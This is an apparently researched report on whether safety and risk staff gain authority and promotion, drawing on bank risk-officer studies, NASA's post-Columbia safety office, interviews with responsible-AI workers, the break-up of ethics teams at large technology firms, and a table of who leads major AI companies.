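Another test supports the opposite conclusion. The researchers needed something that would change a bank's risk management without reflecting the bank's own attitude, so they used how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000. This predicted the strength of a bank's risk management in later years, and the predicted strength was still associated with lower tail risk. The test works only if the changes at other banks had no other effect on the bank, which is hard to verify because banks of similar size may have faced the same new rules and markets. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both explanations are partly true and very difficult to separate.

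The result on pay matters most for standing. When the researchers replaced the whole index with the risk officer's relative pay, banks that paid the officer more had lower tail risk than other banks. But when they compared each bank with itself over time, a rise in the officer's relative pay made no detectable difference to tail risk. The difference between banks may exist because cautious banks pay their risk officers well.

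However, the pay data were poor, which makes a real effect harder to find. Companies have to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, so the researchers had to estimate pay for most risk officers. They also cite a 2009 study by Keys and colleagues, which found that mortgage lenders had fewer defaults on the mortgages they issued when the risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay.

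### NASA's safety organisation

A safety office can have a senior head and still lack power, as NASA's did. In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing all seven crew members. Insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

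After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a commission recommended that NASA set up an independent safety office whose head would report to NASA's top official and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office that July but did not give its head direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Government auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and another review in 1999 again found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

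The arrangement was still in place in 2003. The shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so its budget affected how much safety work it got, and safety experts depended on the people they oversaw for their jobs. One official at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work. The investigators found that the claim NASA officials had made to them, that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, did not reflect reality.

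During Columbia's last flight, engineers who were worried about damage from foam asked for pictures of the shuttle. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. Safety staff attended meetings about the damage but were "largely silent". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this on their lack of expertise and resources of their own. The other side in such meetings almost always had more information and more people to analyse it.

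The investigators compared NASA with organisations with good safety records. The US Navy's submarine programmes do not let the managers responsible for costs and schedules control technical requirements or the money to enforce them. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-commercial research centre, independently checks the Air Force's rockets before launch. These rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The investigators attributed much of the difference to the checks, but the rockets and their missions may also have differed. Because the investigators chose organisations known for their success, the comparison cannot show how often an independent safety office fails.

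The investigators' main recommendation was a separate engineering authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and have sole power to grant exemptions from them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The journalist Warwick quoted one of the investigators, Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The investigators also wanted NASA's central safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

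NASA was slow to make these changes. The Return to Flight Task Group (2004), a panel that monitored its progress, found that NASA was still planning the engineering authority almost a year after the accident. NASA eventually placed the authority under the agency's chief engineer, outside the shuttle programme's chain of command. It also set up a separate centre for technical assessments and restructured its safety office. The task group judged that these changes met the intent of the recommendations on management.

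Seven members of the panel were less satisfied. In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen and colleagues (2005) warned that judging the recommendations one at a time could make NASA's effort look more successful than it was. The independence of the engineering authority remains a concern. *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that NASA's safety panel has stressed the need to keep it strong as the agency relies more on private companies.

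### Promotion for visible results

None of this evidence shows how people reach senior posts. Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied promotion directly, though among sales staff. The Peter Principle is the idea that organisations promote people who are good at their current job even when others would make better managers. The data came from a company that sells sales-tracking software and covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of them to management.

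Workers with high sales were much more likely to be promoted. In an average month, a worker had a 0.23% chance of promotion. Doubling a worker's sales raised that chance by about a third, and being the top seller in a team added another 0.66 percentage points.

The researchers then measured how good the new managers were by comparing the same workers' sales under different managers. The best salespeople tended to make worse managers. If one new manager had sold twice as much as another before promotion, the first manager's subordinates each sold about 6% less.

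This comparison could be misleading, because firms might promote a weak seller only when that person has obvious talent as a manager. So the researchers looked at workers who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many people that month. Among these borderline cases, too, the strong sellers made worse managers than the weak sellers, which means firms had set a lower standard for their top sellers. The researchers estimated that choosing people for management potential alone would have produced managers who were 30% better, measured by their subordinates' sales.

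Workers who often shared sales with colleagues made better managers, but firms were not consistently more likely to promote them. Firms may have had good reason to mostly ignore this information. Sales are hard to fake, but if firms began to reward collaboration, workers could add colleagues' names to sales they had made alone. Promoting the top seller also motivates everyone else and looks fair. Benson and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the firms were making a mistake.

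These firms promoted people largely on measured output, as the theory about hard-to-measure work assumes, even when this gave them worse managers. Preventive work is like collaboration in that a company that promoted people for raising concerns might soon receive many trivial ones. But everyone in the study had sales figures, so it cannot show what happens to people who have none. The firms gave less weight to sales when the new manager would lead a large team. If AI companies do the same, the bias toward measured output should be weaker for their most senior posts.

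### From banks to AI companies

A bank that makes bad loans eventually loses money, and its share price usually falls. Harm from an AI model may fall on people unconnected with the company and may be hard to trace. Directors of AI companies and outside researchers therefore have less evidence for judging whether a head of safety is doing well. There are also too few leading AI companies for a statistical study like those of banks.

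Another difference is that government supervisors have examined banks for decades. Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint risk officers only to satisfy supervisors and give them no real power, though their results count against this. AI companies have faced less pressure of this kind, so they may have made fewer appointments for show. But a head of safety at an AI company may also have less influence than a bank's risk officer of the same rank, because the risk officer can warn that supervisors will object to a deal and the head of safety often cannot.

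The financial crisis gives some reason to think that the findings apply to unfamiliar dangers. One explanation for the crisis is that banks judged risks by past experience and neglected events that seemed very unlikely. Banks with strong risk management still came through it better. But they had long records of ordinary loan losses to learn from, which foresight work on AI lacks.

NASA is closer to an AI company in other ways. Its engineers worked on a complex technology under pressure to meet a schedule, and they had few past failures to study. But no rival was about to launch its own shuttle, whereas a head of safety who delays a new AI model may have to persuade colleagues to let a competitor go first.

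## Interviews and surveys of responsible-AI staff

Since about 2019, researchers have interviewed technology workers who raise concerns about products their colleagues want to launch. Most of these workers did responsible-AI work at large companies, so they dealt with present harms, such as biased algorithms, and spent little time anticipating future ones.

Four studies are the most informative about reward and authority. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 "ethics owners", people who had taken on responsibility for ethics across a company. All but two were team leaders or held similar posts, and all had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and large offices in California. The researchers also attended meetings where ethics owners from different companies discussed their work.

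For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019, leaving out those who did only research. They asked most directly about rewards, including what each company's performance system was supposed to encourage, what it encouraged in practice, and what kind of person it consistently rewarded.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current and former ethics workers at technology companies. Four were with machine-learning staff who had no special interest in ethics. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied the people ethics workers have to persuade. They interviewed 25 American product managers, who decide what a product should do and guide it towards launch, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several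 countries.

### Work outside the job description

In 2019 volunteers did much of the responsible-AI work. Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed did it on top of their official duties, and 14 worked on it alone. Some volunteers investigated possible bias in models about to be deployed. In several cases the company set up a full-time team only after seeing their findings.

Volunteers had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews, and some risked their advancement by doing it. This can happen even when a manager values prevention, because employees who spend time on tasks outside their job description have less official work to show.

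The other 15 interviewees had official responsible-AI roles. Eight had joined from outside and seven had moved from other jobs in the company, most often project management. Most of the 15 said they could shape the role themselves and saw this as an advantage, but other interviewees complained that nobody knew who was responsible for what.

Official roles have since become more common. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies from before 2023 mostly describe individual advocates who improvised. Later ones describe engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts whom companies had hired for responsible-AI work. Some developers had begun to routinely test models for unfair treatment of different groups, which many early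 interviewees had never done.

However, some of the studies describe the new design and policy roles as fragile and responsible-AI teams as badly understaffed. People covered the gaps by working beyond their formal roles, and many blamed this extra work for burnout. Some people who might have built careers in responsible AI chose other work because it had more resources.

The volunteers' problem should affect safety staff at today's AI companies less, because safety is their official job. It may still affect a capabilities researcher who spends a month looking into a colleague's safety concern.

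### Missing metrics

Even people with official roles often had no good way to show what they had achieved. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed named this as one of their biggest challenges. Companies most commonly judged them on work that brought in revenue. Interviewees on product teams had to describe their results in terms of clicks, new users or the rate at which customers left, even when these measures had little to do with the harm they were trying to prevent. Some argued instead that it was much cheaper to fix a problem before launch than afterwards.

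Interviewees also said that performance reviews did not count responsible-AI work and that companies did not reward leaders who dealt with problems early. Some incentives favoured complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. An employee who recommended a simple fix, or advised against using AI at all, would presumably have done badly under such a system.

Ethics owners had noticed the same problem. At nearly every meeting Metcalf and colleagues attended, people discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual personnel reviews. The researchers also point out that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so other employers don't learn of these successes.

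A doctoral student, whom Ali and colleagues call James, described interning at a large company that made its money by keeping users engaged. He said his team wanted to slow down some of the company's AI products, but had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving them alone than by slowing them down. James saw no evidence that strong during his time there. The products stayed as they were in the meantime, so the whole burden of proof fell on the people who wanted a safeguard.

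Engineers wanted a target. When one interviewee recommended software that tests a model for fairness, engineers asked whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%. There was often no answer in law or research. Dave, who worked on protecting users from abuse, had once heard that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the main targets that teams work towards.

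The theory of unmeasurable tasks would predict all this. But Ali and colleagues warn that a push for metrics can also take time away from safeguards that would probably work. Documentation has been a partial success. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which some employees' formal targets had come to include keeping good records of how a model performs, and this kept them doing that laborious work. This does not show that anyone was promoted for keeping such records.

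### Promotion and shipping

A product manager whom Smith and colleagues call Jae made the clearest statement about promotion: "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff." Jae was worried that people were releasing AI products that nobody tracked or audited. But Jae also said that when somebody stops a release without explaining how to go ahead, the product manager cannot ship and so cannot get promoted.

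Jae was therefore talking about the careers of people who build products. The remark isn't directly about how companies promote safety staff, but it suggests why those staff meet resistance. If a reviewer delays a launch for two months, a colleague may miss a promotion, and that colleague might later help decide whether the reviewer gets one.

The survey only moderately supports this view. About 37% of respondents said that a lack of incentives made it harder for them or their team to use AI responsibly, and 46% cited a lack of resources or tools. The most common complaint, which 77% chose, was that it was unclear what responsibility meant. That figure is a little doubtful, because 27% said they faced no challenges at all. The two groups should not overlap, but together they make up more than 100% of respondents. Respondents worked in many industries, and only about a fifth were in information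 technology.

### Who can stop a launch

Few interviewees had the authority to stop anything. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president would defend the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch, because people at the top had no incentive to. Interviewees relied on persuasion instead. Dave would find out which members of a product team had the most influence and make sure they attended when he presented his results. Ayesha, a doctoral student who had worked at several companies, had to get help from engineers without asking too often.

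Persuasion worked with teams that were already interested but often failed with others, and some ethics workers stopped trying. A director at a large company told the researchers he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He also said ethical problems rarely came up there, but academics had repeatedly criticised the algorithms in his part of the company for racial bias.

Several people in Rakova and colleagues' study said that colleagues listened to their concerns because they were senior. By contrast, a data scientist who volunteered with a responsible-AI team found that more senior people made the decisions and did not welcome scrutiny. These accounts are some of the best evidence in these studies that it matters how high safety staff rise, though they rely on people's own explanations of why others listened to them. Senior staff's influence may also come from many years at a company,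 which give them more allies and a better sense of which arguments will work.

It was often unclear who had the authority. Ethics workers tended to think product managers made the decisions, since they controlled schedules and resources. The product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed thought they were only upholding standards that more senior managers had set. One of them, Peter, trusted that colleagues elsewhere in the company had already approved the AI tool he was using. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether their company had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team. So few replies, all from personal contacts, show only that a team can be almost unknown to the people it is supposed to advise.

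Ethics can also become more important to a company without ethics specialists becoming more senior. One person told Metcalf and colleagues that as companies mature, responsibility for ethics moves from engineering managers to directors, executives and the company's top lawyer, who worry about liability. A count of former safety staff among executives would miss this change.

The ethics owners also disagreed about whom they should report to. The options included executives who focused on the company's internal work, such as the chief technical officer, and those who dealt more with the outside world, such as the chief executive or the top lawyer. The study does not show which arrangement worked better.

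Putting safety specialists in senior posts may not be enough to change a company's priorities either. According to a review by Deng and colleagues, middle and senior managers who themselves work on responsible AI often assign new staff to products and models rather than to responsible-AI work. The review bases this on two studies, and these managers may have had little choice.

### Reorganisations and personal risk

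Technology companies often rearrange their teams. James had three bosses during a three-month internship, and he could not find out which projects others had already tried. Reorganisations were stressful for product teams too, but they did more damage to ethics workers, whose influence depended on personal relationships. An ethics worker who moves to a new team has to start winning people over again, whereas a product manager takes over the new team's schedule and budget.

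Objecting to a launch could also be risky. Sam, who had left a large company for a non-profit, told Ali and colleagues that it was dangerous to be very loud about slowing things down. Dave had started the ethics work at his previous company and left because he expected to be the one telling teams to cancel a launch. He had no protection if he did, and he thought people in this position were often too junior to make such decisions.

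Many interviewees said the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 was widely reported. One well-known case can discourage people at many companies, even if their own managers would act differently.

The same complaint appears in the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), which describes interviews with engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name the risks in the systems they built and knew which safeguards they wanted. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in places where "raising concerns costs you professionally". The announcement does not include the number of interviews, and Vlasceanu's team plans a larger survey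 to test the findings.

None of these studies measured how often people who objected lost a promotion or a job. Rakova and colleagues mention that some of their interviewees had left their organisations within about a year, but do not say how many or why, and some departures would be normal in any year.

### What helped

Ethics workers had the most success when they joined a project early. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy, said most of the anger at ethics reviews came from reviewers requesting large changes late. At the design stage, a team could still change direction without missing a deadline.

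Some also changed their vocabulary. Kate, another doctoral student, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and told them that she was there to help them make a better product. This approach works as long as the harm is also a flaw in the product. It would be harder to use in foresight work, where staff may find that a model is dangerous because it works very well.

Formal procedures took some of the burden off individuals. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. Most of these interviewees liked the system. Others envied colleagues in privacy and security, whose checks were already a normal part of development. Many hoped for regulation, because it would give leaders a financial reason to care and give staff a standard to point to. A few of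 Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said their companies had begun to reward internal teaching and risk-taking for the public good. At a workshop where Rakova and colleagues presented their early results, several groups proposed a power to veto an AI system, with nobody able to overrule the veto.

Smith and colleagues tried to measure the effect of leaders' support. They asked respondents whether they took each of eight precautions, such as protecting private data or testing for bias, and whether their leaders were committed to responsible AI. Respondents who reported committed leaders had between 1.9 and 4.4 times the odds of taking a given precaution, after the researchers adjusted for company size and industry.

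Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so these figures can sound larger than they are. If 20% of people without committed leaders take a precaution, their odds are 0.25. Odds 4.4 times as high, the top of the range, would be 1.1, which means 52% of people with committed leaders would take it. That share is 2.6 times as large.

Clear incentives were associated with greater use of six of the eight precautions. The link was strongest for audits, which need money and help from several teams. Incentives made no detectable difference to protecting private data or being open about how a system works, both of which one person can do without much help. The least common precaution, and the one most like foresight work, was attacking the company's own system to find weaknesses, which 14% of respondents had done. The odds of doing this were about 14 times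 as high at companies with a formal policy on generative AI, the largest effect in the survey.

The survey cannot show that leaders or policies caused any of this. Each respondent described both the company and their own behaviour, and conscientious employees may be more likely both to notice a policy and to follow it. A company that already tests its systems may also write a policy to describe that testing.

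### Whose views are missing

More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. This count does not measure what share of companies do so. Most of the studies relied on interviews, with 27 participants on average. Only three included observations of people at work, and two included controlled experiments. Researchers often found participants by asking earlier ones for names, so different studies may have included some of the same people.

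The people who agreed to be interviewed were also unusual, since Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because they had signed confidentiality agreements or their company's lawyers advised against talking. The findings could be too negative if contented employees saw no reason to take part, or too positive if the most frightened employees stayed away.

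There is hardly any testimony from the people who decide on promotions. About a quarter of Smith and colleagues' interviewees were directors, and most of Metcalf and colleagues' were team leaders, but neither group of researchers asked them how they had chosen between candidates. A manager might say that an ethics worker wasn't promoted because they were poor at the job or because the company had no vacancy. Like responsible-AI staff, people in many support departments would probably say that they had too few resources and too little attention from executives.

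The results may not apply to people who do foresight work at AI companies. Many responsible-AI staff came from the social sciences, philosophy or law and could not easily switch to building models. A safety researcher with strong engineering skills often can, and so has more bargaining power. But missing metrics should be a bigger problem in foresight work, which often has no events to count.

### Staff at the leading AI companies

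Studies of staff at the companies that build the most capable models have mostly covered topics other than promotion. For example, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews from August and September 2025 with people including seven research scientists at such companies and four who had left one. The questions concerned the automation of AI research and how companies decide to deploy their systems.

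Other interviews deal with how staff raise concerns. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal to the leading companies, reports that many current and former employees did not know, understand or trust the internal channels for doing so. One said they were "not well-informed" about their own company's procedures. People campaigning for better channels have a reason to stress such answers, but if the answers are typical, some safety staff may leave without ever making a formal complaint.

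AIWI, a non-profit that promotes protections for AI employees, has developed a larger survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI, and covers what stops people from speaking up and what happens to the concerns they raise. Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI has said it will not rank the companies, so the survey is unlikely to show whether safety staff fare better at one than at another.

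Companies do not always welcome such questions. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* quotes AIWI as saying that one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at the company's employees. Researchers may have to ask about pay and promotion without an employer's help, which would again leave them relying on staff who volunteer.

### The teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

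Three large companies broke up or reorganised well-known ethics teams between 2020 and 2023. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In late 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. Gebru set conditions for agreeing and said that if Google did not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, wrote that the paper ignored relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication.

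Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she reportedly searched her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential files outside the company. That month it put Marian Croak, a vice president, in charge of its responsible-AI research. The work had a more senior head than before, but the two people who had built the team were gone, and other researchers left in protest. In April 2024 Google announced that it would move its research division's responsible-AI teams to Google DeepMind so they would be closer to the people who build the models.

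Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers and engineers apply the company's AI principles to products. According to the newsletter Platformer, it had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. A vice president told staff at the time that top executives were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023 during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

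Microsoft said it had put more responsible-AI staff into product teams and had kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules. In May 2023 it said that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full time. Microsoft still employs researchers in the field, and five of the nine people who wrote Deng and colleagues' 2026 review were at Microsoft Research.

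Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, as the news site The Information first reported. Most members moved to its generative AI product group, and others to its AI infrastructure group. Meta said the move would bring them closer to the development of its main products and that they would continue to support responsible AI across the company.

Microsoft and Meta gave much the same reason, and the interviews partly support it. Ethics workers did better when they joined a project early, which is easier from inside a product team. But a specialist on that team may depend on a manager who wants to launch, much as NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares several cases, concludes that companies can have highly visible ethics structures with little influence on decisions. It attributes this mainly to how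 companies organise the work under competitive pressure, and less to open attempts to silence people.

The later careers of Meta's former team members would help show whether working close to products earns safety staff more credit. If it does, they should have risen faster in the generative AI group than before, while still working on harms. If they rose only after switching to building features, the move helped their careers more than it helped the standing of safety work.

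## Who leads AI companies and where safety staff go

Nobody appears to have traced the later careers of Meta's former responsible-AI staff. An easier approach is to look at who runs the leading AI companies now and check whether they ever worked on safety.

### Who holds the top posts

The table below covers the chief executive, head of research and head of safety at six companies, as of December 2026. A person counts as having done safety work if, before taking their present post, they held a job that was mainly about safety or led published research on it. Managing safety staff as part of a wider job and speaking about AI risk do not count. "None found" means public accounts of the person's career mention no such work. The head of safety is the most senior person with "safety" or "alignment" in their title. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

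Several cases are hard to classify. Since July 2026 OpenAI's safety teams have reported to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026). She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Gizmodo noted that Glaese was already head of alignment, so she counts as having done safety work, but her job now also covers other research. The most senior person who works only on safety is probably Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems. Chen has been responsible for both capability and safety progress since OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), but that does not count as earlier safety work.

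Google DeepMind has had no chief executive since August 2026, when its co-founder Demis Hassabis became chairman. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs it as a senior vice president under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Kavukcuoglu also oversees research. He started DeepMind's deep learning team and led the work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games, according to 9to5Google (2026). Anca Dragan is the company's director of AI safety and alignment, according to *Anca Dragan*, a profile by the research organisation FAR.AI. She trained in robotics, and me.sh's *Anca Dragan* describes her university laboratory's work on how people and machines interact. Some of that work is close to alignment, so it is unclear whether her background counts as safety research.

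At Anthropic, Dario Amodei counts as having done safety work because he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) credits Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, with originating scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, moved to an almost identical job at Anthropic in May 2024, according to *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024). It is uncertain whether he is the most senior person working on safety there.

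Alexandr Wang runs Meta's superintelligence unit, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Microsoft formed a similar team in 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who has long argued for ethical oversight of AI but mostly ran applied projects.

It is unclear who, if anyone, leads safety company-wide at Meta, Microsoft or xAI. Fletcher and Khan recount that users manipulated Microsoft's chatbot Tay into making racist remarks in 2016, and that within two years the company had published AI principles and created an ethics committee. But they note that Microsoft's internal rules do not cover the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud service, and that OpenAI evaluates those models itself. They say xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, has no safety research programme.

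| Company | Post | Holder | Earlier specialism | Earlier safety work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive | Sam Altman | Start-ups and investment | None found | Public record |
| OpenAI | Research | Mark Chen | Image and code models | None found | OpenAI, 2025 |
| OpenAI | Safety | Mia Glaese; reports to Mark Chen | Alignment | Yes | The Next Web, July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Chief executive | Dario Amodei | AI research | Yes | Fletcher and Khan, May 2026 |
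| Anthropic | Research | Jared Kaplan | Physics, scaling laws | None found | Fletcher and Khan, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Safety | Jan Leike (unclear); reporting line unclear | Alignment | Yes | Lazzaro, May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Chief executive (equivalent) and research | Koray Kavukcuoglu | Deep learning | None found | 9to5Google, August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Safety | Anca Dragan; reporting line unclear | Robotics | Unclear | *Anca Dragan*, 2026 |
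| Meta | Chief executive | Mark Zuckerberg | Software | None found | Public record |
| Meta | Research | Alexandr Wang | Training data | None found | Axios, 2026 |
| Meta | Safety | Unclear | | | |
| Microsoft | Chief executive | Satya Nadella | Cloud computing | None found | Public record |
| Microsoft | Research | Mustafa Suleyman | Applied AI | Unclear | Fletcher and Khan, May 2026 |
| Microsoft | Safety | Unclear | | | |
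| xAI | Chief executive | Elon Musk | Cars and rockets | None found | Fletcher and Khan, May 2026 |
| xAI | Research | Unclear | | | |
| xAI | Safety | Unclear; no research programme | | | Fletcher and Khan, May 2026 |

Of the ten chief executives and heads of research in the table, only Amodei had clearly done safety work before, and Suleyman might have.

Nobody knows what share to expect, so one in ten may not be low. Suppose 5% of the people qualified for these posts had worked on safety, and companies chose among them at random. Ten choices would then include at least one such person about 40% of the time. If the share were 20%, ten choices would include at most one about 38% of the time. One in ten is therefore unsurprising at either share.

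The table also offers little evidence about promotion. Altman, Amodei, Zuckerberg and Musk founded or co-founded the companies they run. Nadella was promoted within Microsoft, but he became chief executive in 2014, before the company had AI principles. Only Kavukcuoglu was promoted to his position from within an AI laboratory, and it is not known whether Google considered any safety staff for the job.

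### Google DeepMind's safety leaders

Rohin Shah has been a safety researcher since 2017 and has risen to head Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours called him one of the more influential people to come out of the field.

Dragan, by contrast, was a professor at Berkeley with her own laboratory. She now leads the teams responsible for the safety of current and future versions of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Shah's narrower title suggests that he ranks below her. Dragan, Shah and Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, are among the 30 people who wrote a 2025 paper on the company's approach to AGI safety, listed in Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*. Legg's involvement suggests that safety staff have had at least one ally near the top of the company.

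In December 2025 Shah told Wiblin, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, how safety work gets into Gemini. Developers must produce a single model that meets perhaps 100 requirements, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking many languages. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time, and anyone proposing one should explain exactly what to do and why it will not harm anything else.

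This is much like the burden of proof that responsible-AI staff complained about in interviews, but Shah blames it on complexity and busy colleagues. He thinks Google DeepMind cares about safety, since nothing forced it to pay for an AGI safety team, which existed well before he joined. Even so, he advises outsiders to treat AI companies as if they were apathetic.

Safety tests can stop the company from launching a model, at least over present harms. Shah said the company checks before every launch whether a model will help someone write a suicide note or incite violence, and will not release the model if the results are bad enough.

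Shah's team increasingly wants people who will get obvious safety measures into the product. Compared with two years earlier, it has less need for people who want to work out the ideal solution and write a paper about it. Managers can see when someone has added a safeguard to Gemini, so these recruits should find it easier to show what they have achieved. Shah did not discuss who the company promotes.

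Shah also disagrees with many safety advocates about what companies should promise. Two or three years earlier, some researchers wanted to train models on more alignment research so that the models could help with it. Many now prefer to filter out this material, partly because a model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. A binding promise made then would have committed companies to the older idea. He thinks people put too much emphasis on tests before release, except for harms like those above, where a model's behaviour can change a lot between versions.

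Putting a safety researcher in charge may therefore produce looser rules than outsiders expect. Shah may have learned from experience which rules work, or his job may have changed his views, and an interview is not enough to tell which.

Other staff at the company who tested for future dangers have been less able to stay close to the people who build models. In 2026, two years after bringing responsible-AI teams into DeepMind, Google moved a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, describes staff who feared losing access to Gemini's developers. Some asked to join research teams staying in DeepMind, but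 the company refused. Google said that combining its responsibility teams would give them more influence over the safety of its models.

### Running research and founding companies

Glaese moved from leading alignment work to a post that combines research and safety. Chen told staff that the change would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. The change could also give a safety specialist authority over people who do capabilities work. According to The Next Web, critics argued, without citing figures, that a safety team inside research is less independent and less able to delay a product.

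Lilian Weng has moved between safety and other work. Fletcher and Khan record that at OpenAI she led applied AI research, then safety systems, and then became vice president of research and safety, a title much like Glaese's. She left in November 2024 and co-founded the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. In 2026 she announced that she was leaving it because being a co-founder was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Axios cited a report that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. If so, she has gone from running safety to working on one of the technologies that worry safety researchers most, though she could still do safety work within that project.

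Amodei got his post by co-founding a company, but some founders were senior before they turned to safety. Ilya Sutskever's career is poor evidence that safety work leads to senior posts, because he was already OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist when he began to co-lead its superalignment team. That team studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. He left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build such a system safely before it sells any products.

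A safety researcher can also join a board from outside. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to the company, appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to its board. He had co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback and led safety at the US government's main AI agency, according to 80,000 Hours. Board members can influence a company's norms but do not manage its research day to day.

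### Movement between companies

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of career records to study how AI workers moved between companies from 2010 to 2022. The set has about 535 million employment records from 58 countries and covers ordinary employees as well as leaders. The researchers counted a job as an AI job if its title or description contained at least one of 213 terms in six categories: general technology, predictive AI, generative AI, robotics, automation products and hardware. A change of employer counted as an AI move if the job the person left was an AI job.

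AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of companies that hired the most AI workers made 73% of AI hires in 2022, up from about 56% in 2010. In the United States, a company that had hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for workers in other fields. The difference is small, but it can build up over the years.

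The leading companies still changed often. Li and colleagues scored each company by how many AI workers it attracted, giving more weight to workers from other companies with high scores. On average, 73% of the US companies in the top tenth by this score were still there a year later, compared with 91% in the equivalent ranking for other workers. These percentages don't measure how many employees stayed in their jobs. A company whose score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3% more the next year, after the researchers adjusted for its workforce size and assets. Investors may value these companies for the knowledge that recruits bring, or good prospects may attract both recruits and investors.

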